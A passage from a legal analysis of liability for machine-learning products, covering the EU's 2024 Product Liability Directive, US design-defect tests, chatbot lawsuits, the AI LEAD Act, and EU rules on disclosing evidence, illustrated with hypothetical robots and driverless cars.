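An injured person may be unable to prove that a particular copy was defective, for instance because a fire destroyed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem under the old directive in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015). A maker had warned that a component in some of its pacemakers and implanted defibrillators might fail. Surgeons replaced several devices, and German health insurers sued for the costs, although nobody had shown that those particular devices were faulty.

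The court held that a judge may treat such an implant as defective if products of the same group or production series have a potential defect. Patients depend on these implants so heavily that an abnormal risk of failure was enough to make them defective. The maker could also have to pay for surgery needed to remove the danger.

Recital 30 of the new directive contains a similar rule, but it applies only if someone has already proved another product in the series defective. The recital also presents the rule as a response to the high expectations people have of products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it is uncertain whether the rule extends to home robots. The argument for including driverless cars would be stronger, since a failure can easily kill.

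A claimant may hardly need the rule when cars share a frozen model. Many of the pacemakers may have been sound, so each patient had only a raised probability of carrying a faulty one. By contrast, an expert who measures one car's miss rate in low sun has measured it for every car with the same release, provided that their sensors and settings match. The release number alone may not define the series, however. Waymo's collision with a utility pole depended on both the software and the map, so two cars with the same software could have presented different risks.

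This evidence would help prove the defect but not causation. The claimant would still need to show, for example, that the accident happened in low sun. An owner whose car has never hurt anyone gains little from *Boston Scientific*, because replacing a model usually takes a download rather than an operation, and Article 6 excludes the car's own loss in value.

Robots that keep learning in people's homes become less alike, so a dangerous shortcut learned by one robot proves little about how another behaves. But the robots share the same learning procedure, so if the claimant describes the defect as learning without safe limits, evidence from one robot is relevant to the others.

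### A home robot from 2027 to 2029

Suppose a maker supplies a home robot to a shop in Munich in May 2027, and a family buys it in June. The robot carries trays between the kitchen and the living room and keeps learning from its trips. The maker can send updates at any time. In March 2028 the robot learns to save a few seconds by crossing the top of the stairs at full speed. In August 2029 it knocks a guest down the stairs, and the guest breaks a wrist.

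The guest can claim, because the directive protects any natural person and not only buyers. The public may expect a home robot not to push people down the stairs, and visitors standing on a landing are foreseeable. The maker can't defend itself by arguing that the shortcut arose after the sale, because software within its control caused it. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the shortcut, but a simple simulation would probably disprove this. The guest has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Under a separate ten-year limit, the claim expires in May 2037 unless they have sued by then. If the shortcut was a substantial modification, the ten years run from March 2028 instead.

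**The model was frozen.** If the robot had used the shortcut from its first day, the maker could not argue that the defect arose later. Every robot with that release would tend to behave the same way in a similar house, so the guest could use evidence from other homes.

If the robot could not receive updates, the maker's control probably ended in 2027. The maker could then argue that the defect arose in March 2028. The guest would reply that the defect was the unlimited ability to learn, which was present in 2027. Recital 32 supports the guest, but this is a much closer case. Announcing the end of support while the update servers still worked would not help the maker, because control depends on the ability to send updates.

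Suppose the maker offered a repair in January 2029 and the family never installed it. Recital 51 protects a maker from liability for a missing update if the owner fails to install one the maker supplied. The guest could argue that the defect was the learned shortcut itself, which was still software within the maker's control. The directive does not clearly resolve this conflict. If the court finds the robot defective, the family's failure to install the repair does not reduce the guest's compensation, although it could reduce a family member's compensation if that person had been hurt.

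A new release removed the shortcut. If the maker issued it in September 2029, a month after the accident, the release would not by itself prove the old software was defective, but the guest could still use it to show that a safer robot was possible.

If the maker supplied the robot to the shop on December 1, 2026, and the family bought it in January 2027, the old rules would probably apply. The applicable rules depend on when the robot was first supplied on the EU market, which includes supply to a shop for resale.

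### Old products and national laws

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. As first published, Article 2 covered only products supplied after December 9, while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products supplied before that date, so neither directive covered a product first supplied on December 9. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), which the EU published on May 7, 2026, closed the gap by changing the date in Article 2 to "after 8 December 2026". For a robotaxi that a company builds for itself and never sells, the relevant date is its first commercial use in the EU.

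The law is unsettled when a maker updates an older product. Suppose a carmaker sells a car in 2025 and installs a new driving model in 2028, and the new model causes a crash. Article 21 points to the 1985 directive, because the maker placed the car on the market before the law changed. Under that directive, the carmaker can argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the car.

The injured person could argue in two ways that the new rules apply. The first argument is that the update was a substantial modification, which made the car a new product in 2028. Recital 39 supports this, but Article 2 refers to products "placed on the market", which Article 4 defines as their *first* supply. The second is that the new model is a separate software product, first supplied in 2028. Recital 13 allows software to be a product on its own, but a carmaker would answer that the model was only a component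 of an old car. The German bill keeps the old law for products placed on the market before December 9, 2026, and its transitional clause doesn't mention updates. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide, and its ruling could affect millions of cars that receive remote updates.

Germany finished its legislation in time. The government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the act on October 8 and Germany promulgated it on October 27. The bill replaces an act from 1989 and closely follows the directive on continued learning, control, recalls and the defenses.

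Austria was much further behind. Its justice ministry submitted a draft to parliament on October 23, and consultation ended on November 12. As of December 4, five days before the deadline, the government had not introduced a bill. If Austria misses the deadline, an injured person there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret the existing 1988 act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, and the injured person might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state.

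## How US courts test learned behavior for defects

The EU directive applies one test of expected safety to every kind of defect, but American courts sort defects into three categories, and an injured person has to prove something different in each. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A *design defect* is a danger in the design, which every copy shares. A *warning defect* is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out these categories in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). State courts often follow the Restatement but don't have to.

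Product liability is nominally strict for manufacturing, design and warning defects. But Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts in design cases may consider whether a safer design was available, which resembles an inquiry into the maker's care. Dickinson (2026) describes the same shift toward negligence in warning cases in *Law Proofing the Future*. Claimants therefore have good reason to prefer the manufacturing category, where the maker's care is irrelevant.

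The car whose detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50 in low sun shows how the categories differ.

### Manufacturing defects when every copy matches

Courts usually identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its design or with other units from the same line. That comparison finds no difference when every car has the same learned flaw. A claimant could prove a manufacturing defect if a faulty download had corrupted one car's model, or if a technician had mounted one camera crooked. Otherwise the maker will argue that the car left the factory as designed.

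The claimant could reply that nobody designed the weights. The engineers intended to make a detector that finds pedestrians, and training was supposed to produce it. If a furnace runs too cold for a week, that week's axles all match, but they are softer than the design requires, and a court would treat them as defectively manufactured. On this view, a detector that misses pedestrians also departs from its intended behavior, and the claimant does not have to show that a better design existed.

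This argument is strongest if the maker wrote down a limit. If its safety file allowed at most 1 miss in 500 in any lighting, a rate of 1 in 50 is ten times the limit. Without a written limit, the argument is too broad. The engineers presumably wanted the detector to find everyone, so every miss would be a manufacturing defect and the maker would pay for every resulting injury. But a rule based on written limits would favor makers that write none.

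The furnace comparison has another problem. A cold furnace is a lapse in a process that normally works, but the low-sun weakness is the normal result of training on those data with that objective. People chose the data and the objective, and such choices look like design. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Senate, takes this view. It defines an AI system's design to include the selection of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that the usual development process produces.

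### Warnings that nobody can act on

The maker could state in the manual that the detector is less reliable in low sun. Such a warning might prevent an accident if a human driver is supervising, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in 2025. A passenger in a driverless car can do little with the warning, and the pedestrian will never read it. A warning also generally does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out.

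Courts usually also require proof that the maker knew or should have known of the risk. A maker that never tested its detector in low sun can truthfully say it did not know. The claimant would answer that low sun is common and that a careful company would have tested for it.

### Two tests for a dangerous design

Most learned defects therefore fit most naturally into the category of design defects. American courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ on which one applies.

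Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over ChatGPT, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works well for plain failures, since everyone expects a driverless car to stop for a person standing in front of it at noon. But ordinary consumers have no settled expectation of how often its detector may miss someone in low sun. California courts reserve the test for products that a jury can judge from everyday experience.

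Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In its simplest form, the design is defective if

B < P × L

where B is the extra cost of a safer design, P is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Many states require the claimant to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced the risk. California is kinder to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

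### What a safer trained model would be

An engineer can draw an alternative design that moves a badly placed fuel tank, but a claimant can't specify a better set of weights for a model. The claimant can only propose a change to how the weights were produced or to the system around them.

The maker could have trained the detector on more recordings of pedestrians in low sun. This is often the most obvious fix, but it is hard to prove that it would have worked, because an expert would need the maker's data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Training also starts from arbitrary weights, so two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different detectors, and a careful expert would repeat the experiment.

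The engineers of the warehouse cart could have trained it with a different objective, setting the penalty for hitting a person at 3,000 points instead of 1,000. A jury can easily understand this change, but its side effects are less clear, since a cart with a very high penalty might learn to stop constantly.

A programmer can add a rule that slows the car whenever its cameras detect glare, and an expert can test that rule without retraining anything.

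An alternative design could include a thermal camera, which detects body heat and is less affected by glare than an ordinary camera. If a rival already sells a car with one, the maker will have trouble arguing that the design is impractical.

The maker could have blocked automated driving in low sun. It might argue that a car with this limit is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument if the change would remove what buyers wanted.

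In federal court, a claimant can't use a maker's later fix to prove that the old design was defective, even though the maker's next release may be the best example of a safer model. The claimant may use it to show that the fix was feasible, if the maker disputes that. Cruise's finding that its new software would have avoided the 2022 collision would therefore be less useful to an American claimant than to a European one.

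### A comparison of costs and benefits

Suppose the maker sells 100,000 of these cars, each of which lasts ten years and encounters ten pedestrians a year in low sun. At 1 miss in 50, each car misses 0.2 pedestrians a year. Suppose also that 1 miss in 1,000 causes an injury and that the average injury costs $500,000, counting deaths. The expected harm per car is

0.2 × 1/1,000 × $500,000 = $100 a year

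or $1,000 over the car's life. Four possible changes might then compare as follows, again with invented figures:

| Change | Harm avoided per car | Cost per car | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with more low-sun data | $750 | $150 | +$600 |
| Slow down in glare | $600 | $420 | +$180 |
| Add a thermal camera | $900 | $1,200 | −$300 |
| Block automated driving in low sun | $1,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |

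Retraining the whole fleet costs $15 million and reduces the miss rate in low sun to 1 in 200. The cost of slowing down is mostly passengers' time, two hours a year valued at $20 an hour. A claimant needs only one reasonable alternative, so retraining would be enough to show a defect.

The result depends heavily on the share of misses that injure someone. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, retraining would avoid only $75 of harm per car, less than it costs. The result also depends on the baseline. An $800 thermal camera would be worth adding to the original car but not to the retrained one, where it could prevent at most the remaining $250 of harm.

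Retraining a model can also make it worse at something else, a problem that relocating a fuel tank usually doesn't raise. Each car misses about 0.8 pedestrians a year in ordinary conditions. If retraining increased that number by a fifth, the car would miss 0.16 more pedestrians a year in ordinary conditions and only 0.15 fewer in low sun. If all misses are equally dangerous, the benefit disappears. Under the Restatement, an alternative is not good enough if it introduces other dangers that are at least as great. A claimant's expert therefore needs to test a retrained detector in ordinary conditions as well as in low sun.

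### Inferring a defect from the failure itself

A claimant can sometimes succeed without proving a specific fault. Under the *malfunction doctrine*, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and the evidence does not point solely to other causes. A related doctrine in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur*, lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless.

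Dickinson's main example is the Toyota sudden-acceleration litigation. In 2013 a federal court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify "a precise software bug" that would open the throttle. That reasoning applies well to learned systems, which may have no bug to find. If a driverless car with clean sensors runs into a parked fire engine in daylight, the jury doesn't need to know which weights caused the crash to find a defect.

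The defect must have existed when the maker sold the product, which is easier to infer if the model is frozen. A maker can often blame the failure of an old brake on wear or bad repairs. A model's weights don't wear out, although the product's cameras do. If a product keeps learning, the maker can argue that the dangerous behavior arose after the sale. The claimant would then have to describe the defect as a lack of limits on learning, as in Europe.

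The malfunction doctrine helps claimants less when the maker has a plausible explanation of its own. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a car on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier and its driver died. The plaintiffs blamed the design, while Tesla blamed the driver's inattention, as Dickinson recounts. The doctrine is also little help to the pedestrian hit in low sun. Human drivers hit people in such light too, and even a good detector occasionally misses someone, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect. The claimant needs the detector's miss rate and some standard for judging it.

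### Human drivers, rival systems and the fleet's record

The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have argued that a computer driver should owe the same care as a competent human driver. A jury can apply this standard without statistics. If a car hits a pedestrian, for example, the jury can consider whether an attentive person would have seen the pedestrian and stopped. But people and machines have different weaknesses. If low sun would also have kept a competent driver from seeing the pedestrian, the maker would escape liability, even if retraining at $150 per car could have prevented most such accidents.

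The rule on alternative designs favors a comparison with the best comparable system. A rival car that reliably detects pedestrians in low sun shows that better performance is possible, and an expert can test it without seeing anyone's training data. But this standard could make every system except the best defective, including systems much safer than any human driver. The best system in low sun may be mediocre in snow, so claimants could choose a different rival after each accident, and no real car could match them all.

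The law professor Mark Geistfeld argued in 2017 for judging the design by the whole fleet's record. Under his proposal, a maker would meet its duty on driving performance if testing showed its vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The same model drives every car, so the fleet's record is better evidence about the design than a single accident. The standard would also protect a company whose vehicles prevent many ordinary crashes but cause a few unusual ones. Its main drawback is that an average can hide a defect. If the overall record were good enough, the maker would have no legal reason to repair the low-sun weakness.

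Mihailis Diamantis proposed a mixture in 2025, which Dickinson describes. An AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone who performs the same task, human or AI. Suppose human drivers injure 4 people per million miles and AI systems injure 1 on average. If the weights are shares of miles driven and AI drives a fraction s of them, the standard is

4(1 − s) + 1 × s = 4 − 3s

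When AI drives 5% of miles, the limit is 3.85 injuries per million miles. It falls to 2.5 when AI drives 50% and 1.3 at 90%. A system that causes 2 injuries per million miles would be reasonable only until AI drove two-thirds of the miles. The standard therefore gets stricter as technology improves, without requiring every maker to match the best. But it is still an average, so it can hide a localized defect just as the fleet's record can.

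For the low-sun detector, the risk-utility test is better than any of these benchmarks because it focuses on the weakness and whether the maker could have fixed it at a reasonable cost. Courts still need the fleet's record to check that the fix doesn't cause more harm elsewhere. The human benchmark is most convincing as a minimum, because a good average record is a weak defense when a car runs over somebody any attentive driver would have avoided.

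### Whether software is a product

These tests apply only to products. A car that contains a model is plainly a product. Standalone software is harder to classify, because the Restatement defines products as tangible property and includes other things, such as electricity, only if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both products and services, and that harm caused by a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry. Robotaxis may also be hard to classify, since riders buy trips and the operator may never sell a car.

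In the best-known ruling on AI software, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 21, 2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had conversed with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product.

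Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, they have refused to hold video game makers strictly liable for violence allegedly inspired by a game's story. But a Florida state court treated Lyft's app as a product in a lawsuit that blamed the app for distracting a driver. The *Garcia* court later held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, a lack of ways to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

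The line between design and expression is hard to apply to learned behavior. A missing age check is easy to separate from what a chatbot character wrote, but a tendency to encourage a suicidal user comes from training and shows only in the chatbot's words. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A claimant could therefore treat the tendency as a defect by tracing it to choices about data or rewards. A company would reply that this turns every objectionable sentence into a design defect. The problem is largely absent for cars and robots, because a brake command doesn't express an idea.

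The well-known order was only preliminary, because the court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025, the court refused to certify the order for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. That article treats whether the app is a product as an open question, but the court did decide it, at least provisionally, for claims about the app's design. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

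### The lawsuits against OpenAI

No other trial court has to follow *Garcia*, and OpenAI is contesting the same point in two states. In California, the Superior Court's order of February 3, 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* brought together lawsuits from several counties, including *Raine*. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there. A May 2026 article in the National Law Review listed the choice between product and service as an unsettled question and predicted that OpenAI's description would decide the matter if a court accepted it.

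That would end the strict liability claims, but the lawsuits also allege negligence, which doesn't require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports the verdict and argues that California should go further and treat such features as products.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable if a criminal misuses accurate information from a chatbot, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new complaints against the company by state attorneys general and five by private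 plaintiffs in mid-October.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. That case is easier than one in which an AI system did what its training made it do.

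On design defects, the U.S. Senate bill largely follows the Restatement. A claimant who alleges a careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. The bill also includes a version of the malfunction doctrine. Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm. It also forbids contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

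The bill also provides for strict liability if an AI system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. The rule on alternative designs refers only to claims of careless design, so a person hit by the low-sun car could argue that a strict liability claim requires no alternative design. The developer would reply that this reading makes the rule pointless, since every claimant would choose strict liability. The bill's text doesn't resolve the conflict.

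The bill also has no equivalent of manufacturer's control. A court would judge the system at the time of "sale or distribution", and the bill doesn't specify whether each software update counts as a new distribution. If updates don't count, a developer might escape strict liability for a weakness it introduced in one.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Bexis (2025) calls it a floor, because states could still adopt stricter rules. In late August 2026, PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, with no roll-call votes. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King had joined as cosponsors in March.

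Lawmakers have since turned to AI agents that act on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley plans another bill, which would make companies liable for reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so claimants would have to prove more on this point than under the AI LEAD Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

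### Strict liability or fault

Some scholars would have courts stop looking for an alternative design. Dickinson cites three of them. David Vladeck would apply strict liability to fully autonomous machines if nobody can assign fault. Matthew Wansley would apply it to every crash of an automated vehicle. Andrew Selbst favors rules that don't require claimants to prove an alternative design. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a hearing in September 2026 to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

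Gabison and Xian set out two arguments for this position. One is that opaque systems make defects too hard to prove, and the other is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Users may be unable to tell whether an AI system is defective, and couldn't repair it if they knew. The maker of the low-sun car has the test results and can retrain the model. Under strict liability, spending $150 on retraining would save it $750 in compensation, whether or not any claimant discovered that retraining would work. Under a rule based on alternative designs, it has the same incentive only if claimants can prove the alternative in court.

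Gabison and Xian also caution that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose agent and may not want to accept risks they can't estimate. Contracts between developers and users can divide such risks once the law is clear, but they don't help a pedestrian, who has no agreement with either. The paper also suggests that agents come to resemble services as they become more autonomous. Negligence, combined with the kind of responsibility an employer has for those who act on its behalf, may then be more suitable.

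Dickinson argues for keeping the existing law and letting judges adapt it. In his view, a person who can't prove a wrong has no legal basis for compensation, and private insurance deals with unexpected losses more efficiently. He also argues that laws written for a particular technology become outdated and tend to favor large, established companies. But he considers strict liability for physical injuries one of several workable options.

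The choice between a fault-like test and strict liability matters even if the maker does everything reasonable. After retraining, each car still causes $250 of expected harm. Injured people and their insurers bear that cost under a fault-like test, while under strict liability the maker pays it and can add roughly $250 to the price of the car. Supporters of strict liability consider this fair because buyers benefit from the car and pedestrians don't. The best objection is that human drivers usually pay only for accidents they cause carelessly. If makers of automated cars pay for every accident their cars cause, a safer car could have higher liability costs than a more dangerous human driver, and people might be slower to switch.

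That objection is serious, but it is weaker if claimants often fail to prove real defects, because makers of automated cars then pay too little rather than too much. The case for strict liability is strongest when a closed system physically injures a bystander, who had no say in its use and has little chance of proving what a better model would have done. It is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, where the harm may depend mainly on what a user decides to do with an accurate answer.

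## Disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect

Bystanders have little chance of proving what went wrong inside a model, partly because the maker holds most of the evidence, including the model, training records, test results and logs. The injured person may have only a phone video. Fernández Llorca and colleagues illustrate this gap with a hypothetical accident. Someone parks a colorful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with similar colors and looks into a shop window. A street-cleaning robot drives into the stroller, damages it and slightly injures the baby.

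The robot's camera model may have misclassified the stroller as part of the banner. But vandals might have put stickers on the banner to cause that error, a hacker might have taken over the robot, or the city might have failed to install an update. An expert could do little to test these explanations without the robot's logs, which would show whether the stroller appeared in its list of detected objects and whether the raw sensor data looked normal. Even with them, the expert might be unable to rule out that the stroller had no brake on and rolled into the robot's path.

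Article 9 of the European Union's product liability directive allows courts to order the maker to disclose evidence. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances.

### What a court can make the maker disclose

The claimant must first sue and present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. For the stroller, a medical report, photographs of the damage and a witness to the collision would probably be enough. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Article 9 does not affect any national rules on disclosure before a lawsuit.

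A court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, so that claimants can't search a company's files at random. It must also consider the interests of everyone concerned, possibly including passers-by filmed by the robot's cameras.

A trade secret doesn't automatically excuse the maker from disclosure. The court can redact a document, limit who sees it, or limit who attends a hearing. A judge might, for example, let the family's expert examine the camera model at the maker's office without taking a copy.

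A court can require the maker to present its evidence in an understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under recital 42 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. For example, a robot's maker might have to turn raw logs into a timeline of what the robot detected in the 30 seconds before a collision. Rerunning the accident in simulation would be a new experiment rather than a compilation, so a family that wants the maker to do this may have to rely on national law.

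A court can order either side to disclose evidence. If the maker shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, for example, the court can order the family to hand over a phone video.

The directive leaves several matters to national law, including how specific a disclosure request must be and whether third parties must disclose evidence. Suppose a supplier trained the camera model and kept the training records. The family could also sue the supplier as the maker of a defective component, and Article 9 would then apply to it as a defendant.

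National disclosure rules will differ. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that some countries are writing new rules while others rely at least partly on existing ones. Belgium's government accepts that the directive goes further than current Belgian law. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that an official inquiry in Sweden recommended leaving disclosure to existing law.

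DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from Germany's chambers of commerce, objects that the new disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure, warns of fishing expeditions and calls for better protection of trade secrets. The German government apparently doesn't expect many disclosure disputes. Its bill, which the Bundestag published, estimates the extra cost of court staff in the German states at about €66,000, including for the publication of judgments.

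### What to ask for

A request for "everything about the AI" would probably fail the test of proportionality, and the family's expert might not be able to use the result. A request about the stroller accident could instead name the following items:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The software release on the robot, and its changes from the previous release | Whether an update introduced the weakness |
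| Sensor recordings from the minute before the collision | Whether the stroller was moving and the cameras were working |
| Detected objects, confidence values, planned path and motor commands | Whether the robot failed to detect the stroller or detected it and didn't stop |
| Test results for strollers and patterned backgrounds, with the maker's own limits | How often this release misses a stroller |
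| The number of strollers in the training data, and the instructions for labeling them | Whether the data had a gap or systematic errors |
| Reports of similar collisions | Whether the accident was part of a pattern |
| Supervised access to the model | Whether the same release makes the same mistake again |

Asking for a count of the strollers in the training data is better than asking for the data themselves. A count costs the maker much less and reveals fewer secrets, and few families could afford to search millions of images. The weights alone would be of little use, since an expert needs to run the model on relevant scenes, using the methods described in the next section.

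### When a court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10 of the European Union's directive eases the claimant's burden of proof through presumptions in five situations, and the maker can try to rebut each one.

If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the maker has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a maker that never recorded what its robot detected doesn't trigger the presumption by failing to produce such records.

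A court also presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. For example, it might presume a defect if a robot without a legally required emergency stop ran someone over. Failing to follow a voluntary standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 would not trigger the presumption. Recital 46 applies the presumption to products that lack the means to log their operation when EU or national law requires logging.

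The presumption for an obvious malfunction covers accidents where the defect is obvious from what happened, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. It would probably also cover a driverless car that hits a parked fire engine in daylight. The stroller case is less clear, because the maker could argue that even a good detector might miss an object that blends into its background. The presumption is even less likely to apply to a single missed pedestrian in low sun.

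Another presumption covers only causation. If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Under recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. For example, a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun would typically cause collisions with them in that light. A newly discovered failure may have no similar cases at first, but a large fleet running the same frozen model can produce them quickly.

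The last presumption is the most important for learned systems. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link, whichever is at issue, is likely. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both.

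### Machine learning and excessive difficulty

Recital 48 of the European Union's directive gives examples of complexity, including machine learning and a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove, because that would require technical knowledge that a claimant can't reasonably be expected to have.

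Courts still decide case by case whether a presumption applies, and the presence of a trained model isn't enough on its own. If the logs plainly show that the robot detected the stroller and its brakes failed, the family must prove a brake defect in the ordinary way.

The claimant also has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, which is easier than meeting the usual standard. Suppose a driverless car with an established weakness in low sun hits a pedestrian, and an expert puts the chance that this weakness caused the collision at 60%. A court that requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim. If "likely" means more likely than not, the same evidence is enough to presume causation. The directive doesn't give a number, so courts will have to settle what "likely" means.

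Countries may also disagree about how hard proof has to be before the presumption applies. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish draft laws use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive does not expressly permit this, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is allowed.

These presumptions apply only to product liability claims. The Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered fault-based claims. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

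### Defending a model that nobody can explain

If a maker cannot explain why its model failed to detect the stroller, that does not rebut a presumption of defect, because an unresolved question now counts against the maker. But the maker can defend itself without explaining any of the model's weights.

The maker could show that something else caused the accident. Sensor recordings might show that the stroller rolled in front of the robot half a second before the collision, too late for any robot to stop. The maker could also show that the product was as safe as people may expect, using independent tests in which the release reliably detected strollers against patterned backgrounds.

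A maker can also dispute the family's claim that proving its case is excessively difficult. If it has provided clear logs, a test rig and engineers who answer questions, it can argue that the family can now do so in the normal way. The presumption therefore gives makers some reason to build systems that outsiders can examine.

Reruns of the accident are less conclusive. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the same robot might have behaved correctly in nearly the same scene with slightly different lighting, which the maker could use in its favor. The family could reply that a robot is unsafe if a small change in the light can stop it from detecting a baby. Many reruns under realistic variations would be better evidence for either side than one successful rerun.

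### The stroller claim with and without disclosure

Suppose the maker began selling the robot in the EU in 2027. The robot was leaving areas dirty because its camera model kept detecting obstacles that weren't there, so the maker issued an update that ignored detections with a confidence below 0.7 instead of 0.5. The accident happened a month later. Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest such an update as one possible cause, but the figures here are invented.

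**The maker discloses everything.** The logs show that the stroller stood still for 40 seconds and that the model detected it with a confidence of 0.62. The new release ignored it, though the old one would have treated it as an obstacle. The maker's own tests show that the update raised the rate of missed strollers from 1 in 400 to 1 in 60.

The family can now prove both the defect and the causal link without a presumption. The maker might argue that a better release doesn't make another one defective, but the family also has the test results and the failure itself as evidence. A stronger argument would be that the old limit caused dangerous sudden stops. The court would then have to compare the two risks.

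If the robot used an end-to-end model, it might have no list of objects and no confidence values to disclose. The family could still show that the stroller was stationary, the cameras worked and the robot didn't brake. Those facts make a defect likely, and a court would probably presume one under the presumption for excessive difficulty.

The maker still refuses to hand over the logs after the court offers to keep them confidential. The court therefore presumes that the robot was defective, even though the family never learns about the change from 0.5 to 0.7.

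The family still has to prove the damage and address causation. The directive presumes causation when the damage is typical of "the defect in question", but a refusal to disclose doesn't identify any particular defect. The family should therefore describe the suspected defect in its claim as a failure to detect stationary obstacles, since a collision is typical of that defect. A court is unlikely to let the maker benefit from a gap that its own refusal created, but the directive's text doesn't settle the point.

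A maker whose logs show that the stroller rolled has good reason to disclose them, but one whose logs are damaging may do better to refuse. Suppose the family's claim is worth €5,000, but the test results would also help 200 other claimants with similar injuries. By refusing, the maker loses €5,000 but may keep the results from claimants seeking €1 million in total. The directive leaves further sanctions to national law, so whether refusing benefits the maker will depend partly on how strong those sanctions are.

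### The delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

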